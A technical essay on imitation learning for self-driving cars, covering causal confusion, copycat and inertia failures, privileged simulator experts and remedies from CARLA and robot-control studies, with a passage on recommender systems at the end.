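Suppose that recordings show many cars arriving at a T-junction. Half the drivers steer left, which the log stores as $-1$, and half steer right, stored as $+1$. Their camera images look alike, and the log omits where they were going. Cloning with squared error looks for the output $y$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2 = y^2 + 1.$$

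The minimum is at $y = 0$, so the clone drives straight on, which no driver did. If 70% of the drivers had turned right, the output would be 0.4, which matches neither turn. Training with absolute error instead favours the more common turn, so with a 70% majority the clone would always turn right. With an even split, every output from $-1$ to 1, including straight on, has the same absolute error.

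A probabilistic clone learns how often drivers turn each way and picks a side at random with those odds. It makes turns that drivers made, but it takes the one the passenger wanted only half the time, so it gets through five such junctions correctly on about one trip in 32. It also has to stick to its choice, because the steering swings back and forth if it draws a new side for every camera frame. Dean Pomerleau, who trained an early neural network to follow roads, saw a similar oscillation at forks in the 1980s.

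On-policy training doesn't help, because experts asked what they would do at the junction will also answer left half the time. The car's position on the road doesn't reliably help either. Drivers who are going left tend to move over early, so a clone learns to turn left when the car is on the left, even if it has only drifted there by chance.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, gave the model the missing information as a command. They write the driver's action as $E(o, h)$, where $o$ is what the camera sees and $h$ is the driver's internal state, including his intentions. Ordinary cloning fits a function of $o$ alone, so they add a second input, a command $c$ that encodes the part of $h$ that matters at a junction. While recording, the driver pressed a button for "follow the road", "left", "straight" or "right" as his intention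 became clear. When the car drives itself, a passenger or a route planner gives the command. In the T-junction example, every recorded action with the command "left" is $-1$, so a model trained with squared error now outputs $-1$ for that command.

The researchers tried two network designs. One received the command as an extra input, which could have only a weak effect on the network's output. The other had a sub-network for each command and used the command to switch between them. They trained both designs on two hours of human driving in one town in the CARLA simulator, and tested them on 50 routes of at least a kilometre in that town and 50 in a second town.

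Without commands, the policy reached its destination on 20% of routes in the first town and about a quarter in the second. The version with the switch reached 88% and 64%, and the version with the extra input 78% and 52%. A policy that received an arrow pointing to the destination reached only 24% and 30%, because it tended to leave the road and head straight there. In the first town, the policy without commands drove 5.76 km between infractions, compared with 2.34 km for the version with the switch. Codevilla and colleagues explain that the policy without commands was free to take the easiest road at each junction.

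They also tested the method on a one-fifth-scale truck, on a route with 14 junctions. Over three runs, the version with the switch missed no turns and needed human help an average of 0.67 times per run. All the truck tests used commands, so the comparison with ordinary cloning comes only from the simulator.

Their data also shows a simple way to keep correlated noise out of demonstrations. In 12 of the 120 minutes of simulated driving, the researchers added a gradual disturbance to the steering, so that the driver had to bring the car back. They trained on the driver's steering signal without the disturbance. Without these 12 minutes, success fell from 88% to 56% in the first town. An engineer can separate the two signals this way only if the disturbance comes from a known source, so the method does not work for real wind.

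### Horns, ice and haste

To detect what a driver hears, a car usually needs a microphone or another view of whatever made the sound. Kumor and colleagues mention screeching tyres and horns, and their horn example shows that a side camera can sometimes replace hearing. A car that misses a pedestrian's gesture may still see what she does next, but it will have less time to react. If she raises her hand a second before stepping out, a driver who sees the hand can begin braking a second earlier than a car that sees only the step. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres in that second. A camera that covers the kerb would let the car react as early as the driver, provided that it learns in training to recognise the gesture.

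To drive safely on ice, the car may need the forecast that drivers had in the example from Vuorio and colleagues. Suppose drivers on a road travel at 80 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h on icy ones, and one day in four is icy. A clone trained with squared error that has neither the forecast nor any visible sign of ice drives at 70 km/h every day, which is dangerous on ice. A clone that reproduces the whole distribution of speeds is no safer, because it picks one of the two at random. Giving the car the forecast solves this more directly than waiting for a skid to reveal the ice.

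Drivers' habits and haste can often be safely left out of a clone's inputs. A hurried driver may follow the car in front by one second and a patient driver by three, but a clone that follows by two seconds still drives well. By the backdoor criterion, omitting haste does no harm if haste affects the outcome only through what the driver does. Averaging can still fail when drivers choose different manoeuvres. If hurried drivers overtake a slow lorry and patient ones stay behind it, a clone trained with squared error may average the two and straddle the lane marking.

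Engineers who simulate traffic need to reproduce different driving styles. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya and Wulfe (2020) used recordings of real highway traffic to build simulated drivers. They warn that human demonstrations depend on hidden factors that GAIL, the method they adapted, may not capture. Identical, moderately hurried drivers could produce different traffic from a mixture of impatient and cautious ones, even if the average speed were right.

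### Teachers that read the simulator's state

In simulators, the expert is usually a program, because recording people is expensive. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) names two popular sources of demonstrations for CARLA: Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules. Both are *privileged* experts, meaning they read information from the simulator that a real car would have to work out from its sensors.

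In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) recorded four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot that had access to the simulator's internal state. They used the recordings to train a first network, the teacher, whose input was an exact overhead map of the road, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a second network, the student, to predict the teacher's planned path from a single forward camera, the car's speed and a navigation command.

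The teacher was useful because it could show what to do in cases missing from the recordings. Chen and colleagues used DAgger, with the student driving and the teacher as the expert. They also had the teacher give its path under every command at once. In recordings, a car halfway through a left turn is always under the command "left", so the student never learns which path to take there under the command "right". The teacher could provide that path without anyone driving it.

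| How the camera student was trained | Routes completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct cloning of the autopilot | 20 |
| From the teacher, recorded command only | 16 |
| From the teacher, recorded command only, with the student driving | 64 |
| From the teacher, all commands | 96 |
| From the teacher, all commands, with the student driving | 100 |

The gains came from asking the teacher about all commands and about the situations the student got into. Adding a teacher alone brought no improvement. The routes had no other traffic, and collisions and red-light violations did not count as failures, so the results don't show what happens when the teacher reacts to something the student can't see.

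Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian one time in twenty. The teacher's map shows whether she is there, so the teacher stops if she is and otherwise plans to drive ten metres in the next second. Chen and colleagues train the student with absolute error, which is minimised by predicting the median of the teacher's answers, so the student learns to drive ten metres every time. Squared error would give the mean, 9.5 metres, which is hardly safer. A careful driver who couldn't see behind the van would slow down whether or not anyone was there, but this teacher never needs to, so it never demonstrates slowing down. Asking the teacher what to do in the situations the student itself reaches produces the same mixture of answers.

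In the benchmark's dense traffic, however, this mismatch does not seem to have been the main cause of failure. In weather familiar from training, on a newer version of CARLA, the student completed 51% of routes and the teacher 46%, with standard deviations of 3 and 8 points. In new weather, the student completed 39% and the teacher 45%. On empty roads in new weather, the student completed 70% and the teacher 100%. Those roads had no traffic that could be hidden from the student, so its failures there must have come from how it interpreted unfamiliar images.

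### LEAD: an expert that sees less

By 2025, students had stopped improving well short of their experts, although researchers had long assumed that better experts would produce better students. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote the expert PDM-Lite so that a student could imitate it, addressing three mismatches. The original expert reacts to road users that the student cannot see. It has other cars' exact speeds and accelerations, so it can safely leave smaller margins than a student that has to estimate them. It also follows a detailed route, while the student receives only a distant target point.

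To reduce the first mismatch, the new expert ignores pedestrians and vehicles that the student's camera could not see, given the weather and time of day, and responds only to traffic lights in the camera's view. Speed-limit signs are often out of view, so the expert drives no faster than the surrounding traffic. To reduce the second, it brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it does not predict a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across traffic.

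The third mismatch required changes to the student. Its network had added the target point after processing the scene, and Nguyen and colleagues moved this input to an earlier stage. They also gave the student the previous, current and next target points instead of only one. Before these changes, a target in the next lane could make the car steer towards it and ignore obstacles. In the 2017 experiments, the student given an arrow to its destination had failed in much the same way.

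The main measure is the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The two benchmarks are Longest6 v2, with 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive, with 220 of about 150 metres. The table adds one change at a time, and each row gives the average results of three trained models.

| Student's training and inputs | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
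| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| New expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point used earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

On the long routes, more than half of the total gain came from changing the expert, although the amount of data and the places it covered stayed the same. On the short routes, most of the gain came from changing how the student received its destination. The comparison changes everything about the expert at once, so it does not separate the benefit of ignoring hidden road users from that of driving more cautiously. With the improved use of target points, cars left the route more often because they no longer steered sharply back towards the target after a mistake.

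With a larger network, almost twice as much data, and lidar and radar as well as cameras, the student's scores rose to 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive, against the expert's 73 and 97. But the student completed only 87% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, against the expert's 97%. The gap was far wider on 12-kilometre routes in a town absent from training, where the student earned 4.0 on a score adjusted for distance and the original expert earned 58.5. When the training data included that town, the student earned only 14.7. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and suggest on-policy training as the next step.

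They also tested the student's design on recordings from real roads, where adding simulator data improved the scores slightly. But they used the simulator data only to teach the network to recognise its surroundings, leaving out the expert's driving, so those results do not show whether the new demonstrations help on real roads or whether the same approach would work for human experts.

### Training the camera to find what matters

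Some of what a privileged expert knows is visible in the camera image, but the student has not learned to pick it out. *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) uses simulator data to teach the student to do so directly. During training, the network must also predict where nearby road users are, which of them mattered to the recorded path and where those will go next. After training, it receives only images, the car's own state and a route command.

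On 1,494 routes kept out of training, the network trained with the extra labels had an average error of 1.22 metres in its final predicted position, compared with 1.72 metres for an identical network trained without them. The labels reduced the error on 95% of the routes. Networks that received exact positions from the simulator still did better. The extra labels can help a camera policy notice a partly visible cyclist, but not one fully hidden behind a van.

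Khanzada and Kwon ran only *open-loop* tests, which compare predictions with recorded driving without letting the policy act. *Closed-loop* tests, such as those of Nguyen and colleagues, let the policy drive, so its actions affect what happens next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls a low prediction error necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive. Reducing the error by half a metre may therefore make little difference on the road, or a large difference if the improvement comes just before a crossing.

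### Sequential causal imitation from highway traffic

Ruan and Di (2022), in *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning*, studied human drivers, whose knowledge researchers cannot change. They used the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101, which give the positions and speeds of cars every tenth of a second. The recordings omit tail lights, turn signals, the driver's skill and whether the road was slippery. Their method, SeqCIL, uses a causal diagram that includes these hidden factors to choose the policy's inputs.

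The diagram shows why using only the present state is risky. A car's speed is a collider, because it depends on both what the driver did a moment ago and how slippery the road is. Conditioning on the speed alone opens a path from the present action, through the previous one, to the road condition, which also affects the reward. Adding the previous state and action to the inputs closes that path. Ruan and Di train the policy with a version of GAIL.

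The proof that this matches the driver's reward depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a tail light influences the driver but does not directly affect the reward, as the diagram shows. In real traffic, the light warns that the car in front is slowing down, so ignoring it can lead to a worse result. The second is that the driver does not respond directly to how slippery the road is, but a driver who slows for ice does. If either assumption fails, the extra history may not be enough.

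The paper's numerical examples do not support the argument well either. In the first, the tail light always equals the recorded state and cancels out of the driver's rule. The imitator earns only half the driver's reward because it lacks the history, and seeing the light would not help. The second example is meant to show the same failure over several steps, but the driver always chooses action 0 under the printed equations, and an ordinary clone would copy that perfectly.

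Ruan and Di compared five policies on NGSIM and on a synthetic car-following task in which a program served as the expert. The first column of results gives each policy's reward in the synthetic task, where the expert earns 1. The other two columns measure how much the policy's actions differ from those of the highway drivers in NGSIM, with 0 being a perfect match.

| Policy | Synthetic reward | Highway acceleration | Highway turning |
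|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.281 | 0.677 | 0.174 |
| GAIL, present state | 0.196 | 0.412 | 0.872 |
| SeqCIL, present and previous step | 0.892 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| GAIL, three steps | 0.592 | 0.291 | 0.084 |
| GAIL, recurrent network | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.313 |

SeqCIL did best on every measure, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Its advantage over the version with three steps is hard to explain from the diagram. Ruan and Di prove that anything older than the previous step adds no information about the reward, so a third step should do no harm. The difference may have come from training, since a network with more inputs can be harder to fit.

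The highway test was a closed-loop simulation. Each policy controlled one car for up to 20 seconds amid replayed traffic, and the other cars followed their recorded motion except to brake when a collision was near. SeqCIL stayed closest to the real driver's position and speed, and had fewer problems with collisions, hard braking and leaving the road. However, replayed traffic can't show how other drivers would have responded if the car had behaved differently. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later extended the theory to methods that infer the expert's reward.

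### More information for the car, or less for the expert

Engineers have to give the car a destination, since an expert who drove without one would be useless. No ordinary sensor can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so the car needs to learn from an expert that drives cautiously when the view is blocked. For much else, engineers can change either the car or the expert. They can add a microphone to the car or withhold sound from a simulated expert, and they can give the car a radar or have the expert allow for uncertain speeds.

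Tests by Nguyen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each remedy helps. Rewriting the expert raised the driving score on Longest6 v2 by 11.5 points. In a separate comparison, adding lidar and radar to a student with all-round cameras raised it by about 11, from 43 to 54. The two comparisons used different networks and amounts of data, so they do not show which remedy is better, but a student can use both.

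More information helps only if the student learns to use it properly, as the trouble with target points shows. Reconstructing the expert's information from images is also difficult. Chen and colleagues trained one network to predict the teacher's map from the camera and another to drive from the predicted map. Even with disturbed driving in the training data, the two networks together completed only 62% of routes in a new town and new weather, while the ordinary student completed them all. The predicted maps became unreliable when the images differed even slightly from those in training.

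Restricting an expert can make it drive worse, but the rewritten PDM-Lite lost little performance. It scored 73 on Longest6 v2, the same as the original, although it completed 93% of the distance instead of 100%. On Bench2Drive it finished 97% of routes without an infraction, compared with 92% for the original. However, the rules needed careful tuning for driving, and an expert trained by reinforcement learning has no such rules to edit.

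Researchers can also limit the information a human expert acts on. In the simulator experiments of Codevilla and colleagues, the driver saw only the view from the car's central camera, so he could not react to anything outside it, such as a pedestrian behind him. This restriction would be dangerous on a public road, and it cannot be applied to driving that has already been recorded. For new recordings, engineers can instead fit the car with microphones and wider cameras.

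## Driving policies that repeat their last action

A driving policy can learn to ignore the road even when the car has every sensor it needs. Drivers change speed and steering gradually, so what a driver did a moment ago usually predicts what he will do next. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measures these changes in CARLA100, which contains 100 hours of driving by a program in the CARLA simulator. Each recorded action has a steering value and an acceleration value, both between −1 and 1. From one frame to the next, the squared change in the two values together was less than 0.001 in 68.8% of cases and at least 0.1 in only 9.0%.

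A cloned policy can infer the driver's last action even when that action isn't an input. Two camera frames show how far the car has moved, and a speedometer reading of zero suggests that the driver has been braking. The policy can then repeat the last action instead of learning what the driver was responding to. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. When it keeps a stopped car from starting again, they call it the *inertia problem*.

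### A car that never pulls away

Suppose a recording lasts 60 seconds and stores ten actions per second. The driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds with the brake on, pulls away as soon as the light turns green, and keeps the throttle pressed for the remaining 40 seconds. A policy that repeats the previous recorded action is wrong only on the frame where the driver pulls away. It is right on 598 of the 599 frames that have a previous action, or 99.8%.

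When this policy drives, the previous action is its own. It starts with the brake on, so it keeps braking for as long as it runs.

Another policy might look only at the traffic light and misread it on 2% of frames. It would press the throttle by mistake on about four frames while the light was red, but it would set off almost as soon as the light changed. It would get through the junction even though it makes about twelve times as many errors on the recording as the copying policy.

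The copying policy still fails if it chooses actions at random with the frequencies in the recording. After a frame with the brake on, the driver braked again 199 times out of 200, so the car would set off after 20 seconds on average, whatever colour the light was, and then never brake again.

Trained networks usually learn a mixture of copying the previous action and using the image. But once a network can copy, using the light improves its predictions on only one frame in this recording. In the earlier bandit, the expert's past actions were informative because they revealed something hidden from the learner, whereas here the light may be visible to the learner.

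### The brake light on the dashboard

Spencer and colleagues trace reports of this problem in steering back to 2006. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term *causal misidentification* for cases where a cloned policy fails because it relies on something that did not cause the expert's actions.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out has to predict braking from the road, for example from a pedestrian ahead. Both networks fit the recordings, but only the one trained without the dashboard drives well.

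To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks. In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, and Hopper, they added it to the state variables as an extra number. In the video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they showed it as a small symbol in the image. They also trained a comparison network with the same design on the same demonstrations, but replaced the extra number with random noise and left the symbol out of the images.

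Every network predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the networks that were not given the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra symbol lowered both the prediction error on held-out demonstrations and the reward in play.

The researchers had added the misleading input themselves, so they also looked for the same pattern in driving. They reproduce results from a 2019 experiment in which Dequan Wang and others compared two driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies saw the road from above, and one also received the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, scoring 0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better. But it drove only about half as far and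 needed more interventions, averaging 2.94 against 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, though this difference is less certain because the results varied so much.

### NoCrash and the inertia problem

Codevilla, López and colleagues followed up the 2017 experiments with route commands by looking for such failures in heavier traffic (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). They noted that CARLA's original benchmark mostly tested lane keeping and turning, and counted a run as a success if the car reached its goal, even after a collision. Their new benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. A run fails if the car has a hard enough collision or runs out of time.

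The network received a single camera image, the car's speed and a route command. It needed the speed to know when to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with no throttle. As a result, the car stopped too often and had trouble setting off again.

They tried to remedy this by training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as a second output, alongside the controls. This pushed the image-processing part of the network towards picking up cues such as free space ahead and the colour of traffic lights, so the controls depended less on the speedometer. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over three test runs, for policies trained on ten hours of driving.

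| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, without speed prediction | With speed prediction | New town and weather, without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction helped in every condition, but some cars still failed to move. Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of runs that failed this way rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours performed best. The researchers explain that extra hours add mostly ordinary driving, which strengthens the habit of staying still, and few of the unusual moments that would correct it.

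Results also depended on the random seed used in training. In dense traffic, one policy pressed the throttle harder and hit other cars more often, while another that differed only in its seed tended to stop when there was no threat and ran out of time. If each method is trained only once, a method could therefore appear to fix the problem only because of a lucky seed.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

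A car that stays stopped at a green light may be copying its last action, or it may have failed to detect the light. To measure copying separately, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. If a clone relies on its past actions more than the expert did, its next action should be easier to predict than the expert's.

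The experiments used six simulated robots rather than cars. The experts were programs that saw the complete state, while the clones saw only the joint positions in the current and previous frames. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The squared prediction error was about 3 times smaller for the clone in HalfCheetah, 8 times smaller in Hopper and 39 times smaller in Humanoid. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One clone controlling a two-legged walker kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and the walker fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

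However, the second frame raised the reward in five of the six tasks, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. A policy can copy too much and still perform better with history than without it, so a drop in performance when history is added is not a reliable test for copying.

Chuang and colleagues tested driving policies more directly by changing only the history. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen not to stop, then replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. An ordinary clone that used history switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases. The frozen frames also make a moving car ahead look stationary, so a few of these stops may have been sensible, but the researchers describe others with a clear road and no red light. The clone's decision therefore depended heavily on the car's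 apparent past motion, though the experiment does not explain why training produced that dependence.

### The dispute over the cause

De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal diagram. The previous state and action, which they write together as $Z_t$, influence every part of the current state, including parts the driver ignores, such as the brake light. They call $Z_t$ a confounder because it creates a correlation between the ignored parts and the driver's next action.

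Spencer and colleagues reply that $Z_t$ is fully recorded. An input $s$ and an action $a$ are confounded only if $P(a \mid s)$ differs from $P(a \mid do(s))$, and they found no true confounder in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model that can represent the expert, cloning would learn to ignore the brake light. They therefore blame limited data or a limited model, and see copying the last action as an especially visible case of covariate shift. The clone's few errors occur mostly in situations that the recordings seldom contain, and its own actions then make those situations common.

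Part of the disagreement is about which input to consider. Let $l$ be the brake light and $x$ the rest of the view. If the light is on, the driver was braking a moment ago and is probably still braking, so $P(\text{brake} \mid l)$ is high. Switching the light on by hand would not make him brake, so $P(\text{brake} \mid do(l))$ is only his usual rate of braking. The light on its own is therefore confounded with the action, as de Haan and colleagues claim. But if $x$ shows everything the driver responds to, then

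$$P(\text{brake} \mid x, l) = P(\text{brake} \mid x, do(l)) = P(\text{brake} \mid x),$$

and the complete input is not confounded, as Spencer and colleagues claim.

Shao and colleagues fit the problem into their own framework by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden confounder that affects both the braking and the dashboard light. They put the hazard in the part of the hidden factor that the expert does not observe, which is odd because a driver who brakes for a hazard must have noticed it. They also stress that the problems studied by de Haan, Spencer and Wen differ from their own because the confounder in those problems is contained in the observations or recorded outright. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction between causal confusion, which involves misleading variables in the recorded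 data, and hidden confounders.

### A test that separates the explanations

The traffic-light recording shows how an engineer could find out which explanation applies. Whenever the driver's last action was to brake, he pulled away on the next frame one time in 200. Now suppose that someone stops the car at a random moment in the 60 seconds and asks the driver what he would do. The light is green two-thirds of the time, so

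$$P(\text{go} \mid \text{stopped}) = 0.005 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{go} \mid do(\text{stopped})) \approx 0.67.$$

If the camera shows the light, the difference disappears once we compare frames in which the light is the same colour. A driver stopped at a green light goes, both in the recording and when someone puts him there. A clone that stays put has failed to learn this from the single frame, which shows the green light, and the explanation of Spencer and colleagues is correct. If the light is outside the camera's view, it is a hidden confounder, and no way of sorting the frames removes the difference.

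In a simulator, an engineer can run this test by placing the expert in situations that match everything the learner receives as input, then comparing his actions with the recorded ones. Matching only part of the input would make the test find confounding that the learner could have avoided. If the actions agree, the learner's problem comes from its data or its model. If they differ, the recordings lack something that influenced both the input and the action.

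Another test is to add recordings of many runs that begin with the car stopped at a green light. If the light is visible to the clone, these recordings can teach it when to go, without new sensors. Otherwise they only make it go more often, including at red lights.

Existing experiments offer only some of this evidence. Spencer and colleagues used stronger optimisation and different models to repeat experiments by de Haan and colleagues, and they report that cloning produced reasonable results. Better fitting cannot remove hidden confounding, so the result supports their explanation for those tasks. It also matches the finding that some of the networks with the extra input caught up given enough demonstrations.

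NoCrash is harder to classify. Inertia failures increased with more data, which might suggest a hidden confounder, but the extra hours mostly repeated familiar driving and did little to fill gaps in the data. The expert also read the exact positions of cars and pedestrians from the simulator, so it may sometimes have stopped for something the camera missed. The same recordings could have had both a hidden confounder and gaps in coverage.

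### Hiding the past or changing what counts

If a policy repeats its last action because it can see its past, an obvious remedy is to show it only the current frame. Chuang and colleagues compared this remedy with several alternatives on NoCrash. They withheld the car's speed from every method so that a single frame would lack important information. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100 in the familiar town and weather, averaged over three trained policies.

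| Training method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Current frame and history | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| History, with past frames dropped at random | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| History, with adversarial removal of the last action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| History, with more weight on changes of action | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| History, with expert queries (DAgger) | 69.7 | 42.7 |
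| History, with prediction of the change in action | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Hiding all past frames from the policy did the most harm, because a single frame doesn't show whether the car ahead is slowing down. Dropping past frames at random during training is a compromise, since the policy still has access to history but can't depend on it. In dense traffic, this was barely better than leaving the history intact.

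Training can give more weight to moments when the action changes unexpectedly, which are rare in the recordings. In the traffic-light example, the frame where the driver pulls away would count for much more than the hundreds where he carries on as before. A policy would then score less well by copying the last action, and would be more likely to learn to respond to the light. In the test with frozen frames, this method reduced unjustified switches to stopping from 40.9% to 23.0%.

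Chuang and colleagues' method trains one network on the history to predict only the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. In the traffic-light example, a network that always predicts no change would be right on all but one frame. To do better, it has to detect what makes the driver change his action, such as the light turning green. A second network combines the resulting features with the current image and chooses the action. Training the second network doesn't alter the first, which prevents the shortcut from returning. With this method, frozen frames switched the decision to stopping in only 16.2% of cases.

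The reason for this improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. When the researchers trained the history network to predict the *previous* action instead, the information they wanted to remove, the policy still completed 47.0 runs in dense traffic, compared with 34.1 for the ordinary clone with history and 52.0 for the full method. Much of the gain may therefore come from separating the two networks, whatever the history network predicts.

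### Removing the last action with an adversary

Wen and colleagues try to remove the misleading information inside the network, where an encoder turns recent observations into features and the policy uses them to choose an action. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the same features, and they train the encoder to make those predictions fail.

Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next one, because the two are usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action, so the encoder only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action does not already reveal. For example, when a driver pulls away, the features may show that it is time to press the throttle, but should not show that he was braking a moment before.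 The method also adds noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they contain, which discourages the network from keeping other irrelevant details.

The table gives the average rewards in their six robot tasks.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
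| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The adversarial method improved on cloning with two frames in every task, and its policies repeated themselves less. But in Humanoid it earned less than a seventh of the expert's reward, so copying the last action can't have been the only obstacle. It also didn't work well on camera images, a limitation Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In Chuang and colleagues' driving tests, it did worse than the ordinary clone with history.

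### Finding the causes by trial

All these methods rely on the researcher already knowing that the last action is the misleading variable. De Haan and colleagues tried to find the misleading variable automatically by training a single network that works with any combination of its inputs switched off. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, and each is a different guess about which inputs influence the expert.

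The program then tests the guesses, either by asking the expert about states where the guesses lead to very different actions or by letting the policy act and measuring its total reward. To avoid trying every combination of inputs, it estimates how much each input helps or harms on average and tests the promising combinations more often.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the program found the right inputs after tens of trial runs, while GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to match it in Hopper. In the video games, trial runs worked but expert queries did not, perhaps because agreeing with the expert more often doesn't always earn more points. The method also needs each input to represent a single variable. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The pixels of a camera image also mix variables, so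 the program first has to separate the image into meaningful ones.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to CARLA without trial runs. It compressed an overhead view of the scene into 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's next speed. This test identifies causes only if the variables include everything that influences the speed, which is a strong assumption in traffic.

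Samsami and colleagues report more than 75% fewer inertia failures and more than 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. They measured both because a driving policy can avoid standing still by applying more throttle, but it then hits other cars more often. If researchers report only one of these failures, their method may have reduced it by increasing the other.

### Letting the policy make its own mistakes

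In the traffic-light example, the copying car stays stopped through all 400 green frames. With DAgger, the expert labels each of these frames "go", while the original recording had only one frame of a stopped car at a green light. A policy trained on these labels can no longer do well by repeating its previous braking action.

ALICE, the simulator method of Spencer and colleagues, has a similar effect. It compares how often the policy and the expert reach each situation, then weights the recorded frames by the ratio. The copying policy spends 400 frames stopped at a green light and the driver spent one, so the frame where he pulls away gets a weight of 400. ALICE then trains a new policy on the weighted frames, runs it, and repeats the process.

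If the light is outside the camera's view, neither ALICE nor DAgger can fix the policy, and the car needs a better view. Under ALICE, all frames of a stopped car look the same to the policy and get the same weight, so braking still seems right 199 times out of 200. Under DAgger, the expert would answer "go" on 400 of the 600 frames, and a policy that can't see the light would learn to go whatever its colour.

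Expert queries also did not always give the best results when the information was available. In dense NoCrash traffic, DAgger completed 42.7 runs after 150,000 queries, fewer than the method that predicted changes in action from recordings alone. DAgger did much better in the robot tasks of Wen and colleagues. In Walker2d, it scored 2,170 with 1,000 queries, compared with 1,296 for the adversarial method.

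### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

The copying policy at the traffic light would do very well in an open-loop test but fail a closed-loop one. Wen and colleagues measured both kinds of performance in Hopper. Training with the adversary, but without the added noise and penalty, raised the squared error on held-out expert actions from 0.00089 to 0.00948 and also raised the reward from 293 to 683. Choosing between these policies by their accuracy on recordings would therefore have selected the worse one.

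A policy that plans a path can use the same shortcut by assuming that the car will keep its current speed. In a hypothetical set of three-second clips, drivers keep a steady speed in 98% of clips, and the policy predicts their final position to within 0.1 metres. In the other 2%, the driver brakes at 4 m/s², and the prediction is 18 metres too far ahead. The average error is still only 0.46 metres. A policy that brakes when it should but is 0.6 metres off in every clip has a higher average error.

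Some researchers still report only open-loop results. For example, the camera network that Khanzada and Kwon described in 2026 receives the car's own state, so it could in principle learn to repeat its last action. Their tests can't show whether it would set off again after stopping by mistake.

Closed-loop scores are now much better than in the NoCrash experiments, which used networks from 2019 to 2022. The best student policy of Nguyen and colleagues scored 95 on Bench2Drive in 2025, which a policy that never pulled away could not have done. But a driving score combines many kinds of failure, and a car that waits too long at a few junctions loses points just as one that misses a turn does. To find out how much policies still copy their last action, researchers would have to count both collisions and the cars that stay stopped after the road has cleared.

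## Recommender users as experts

A driver's actions largely determine what he sees next, but a recommender user has less control because a program fills her screen before she chooses anything. If that program used information about her that is missing from the log, her recorded clicks depend partly on that information.

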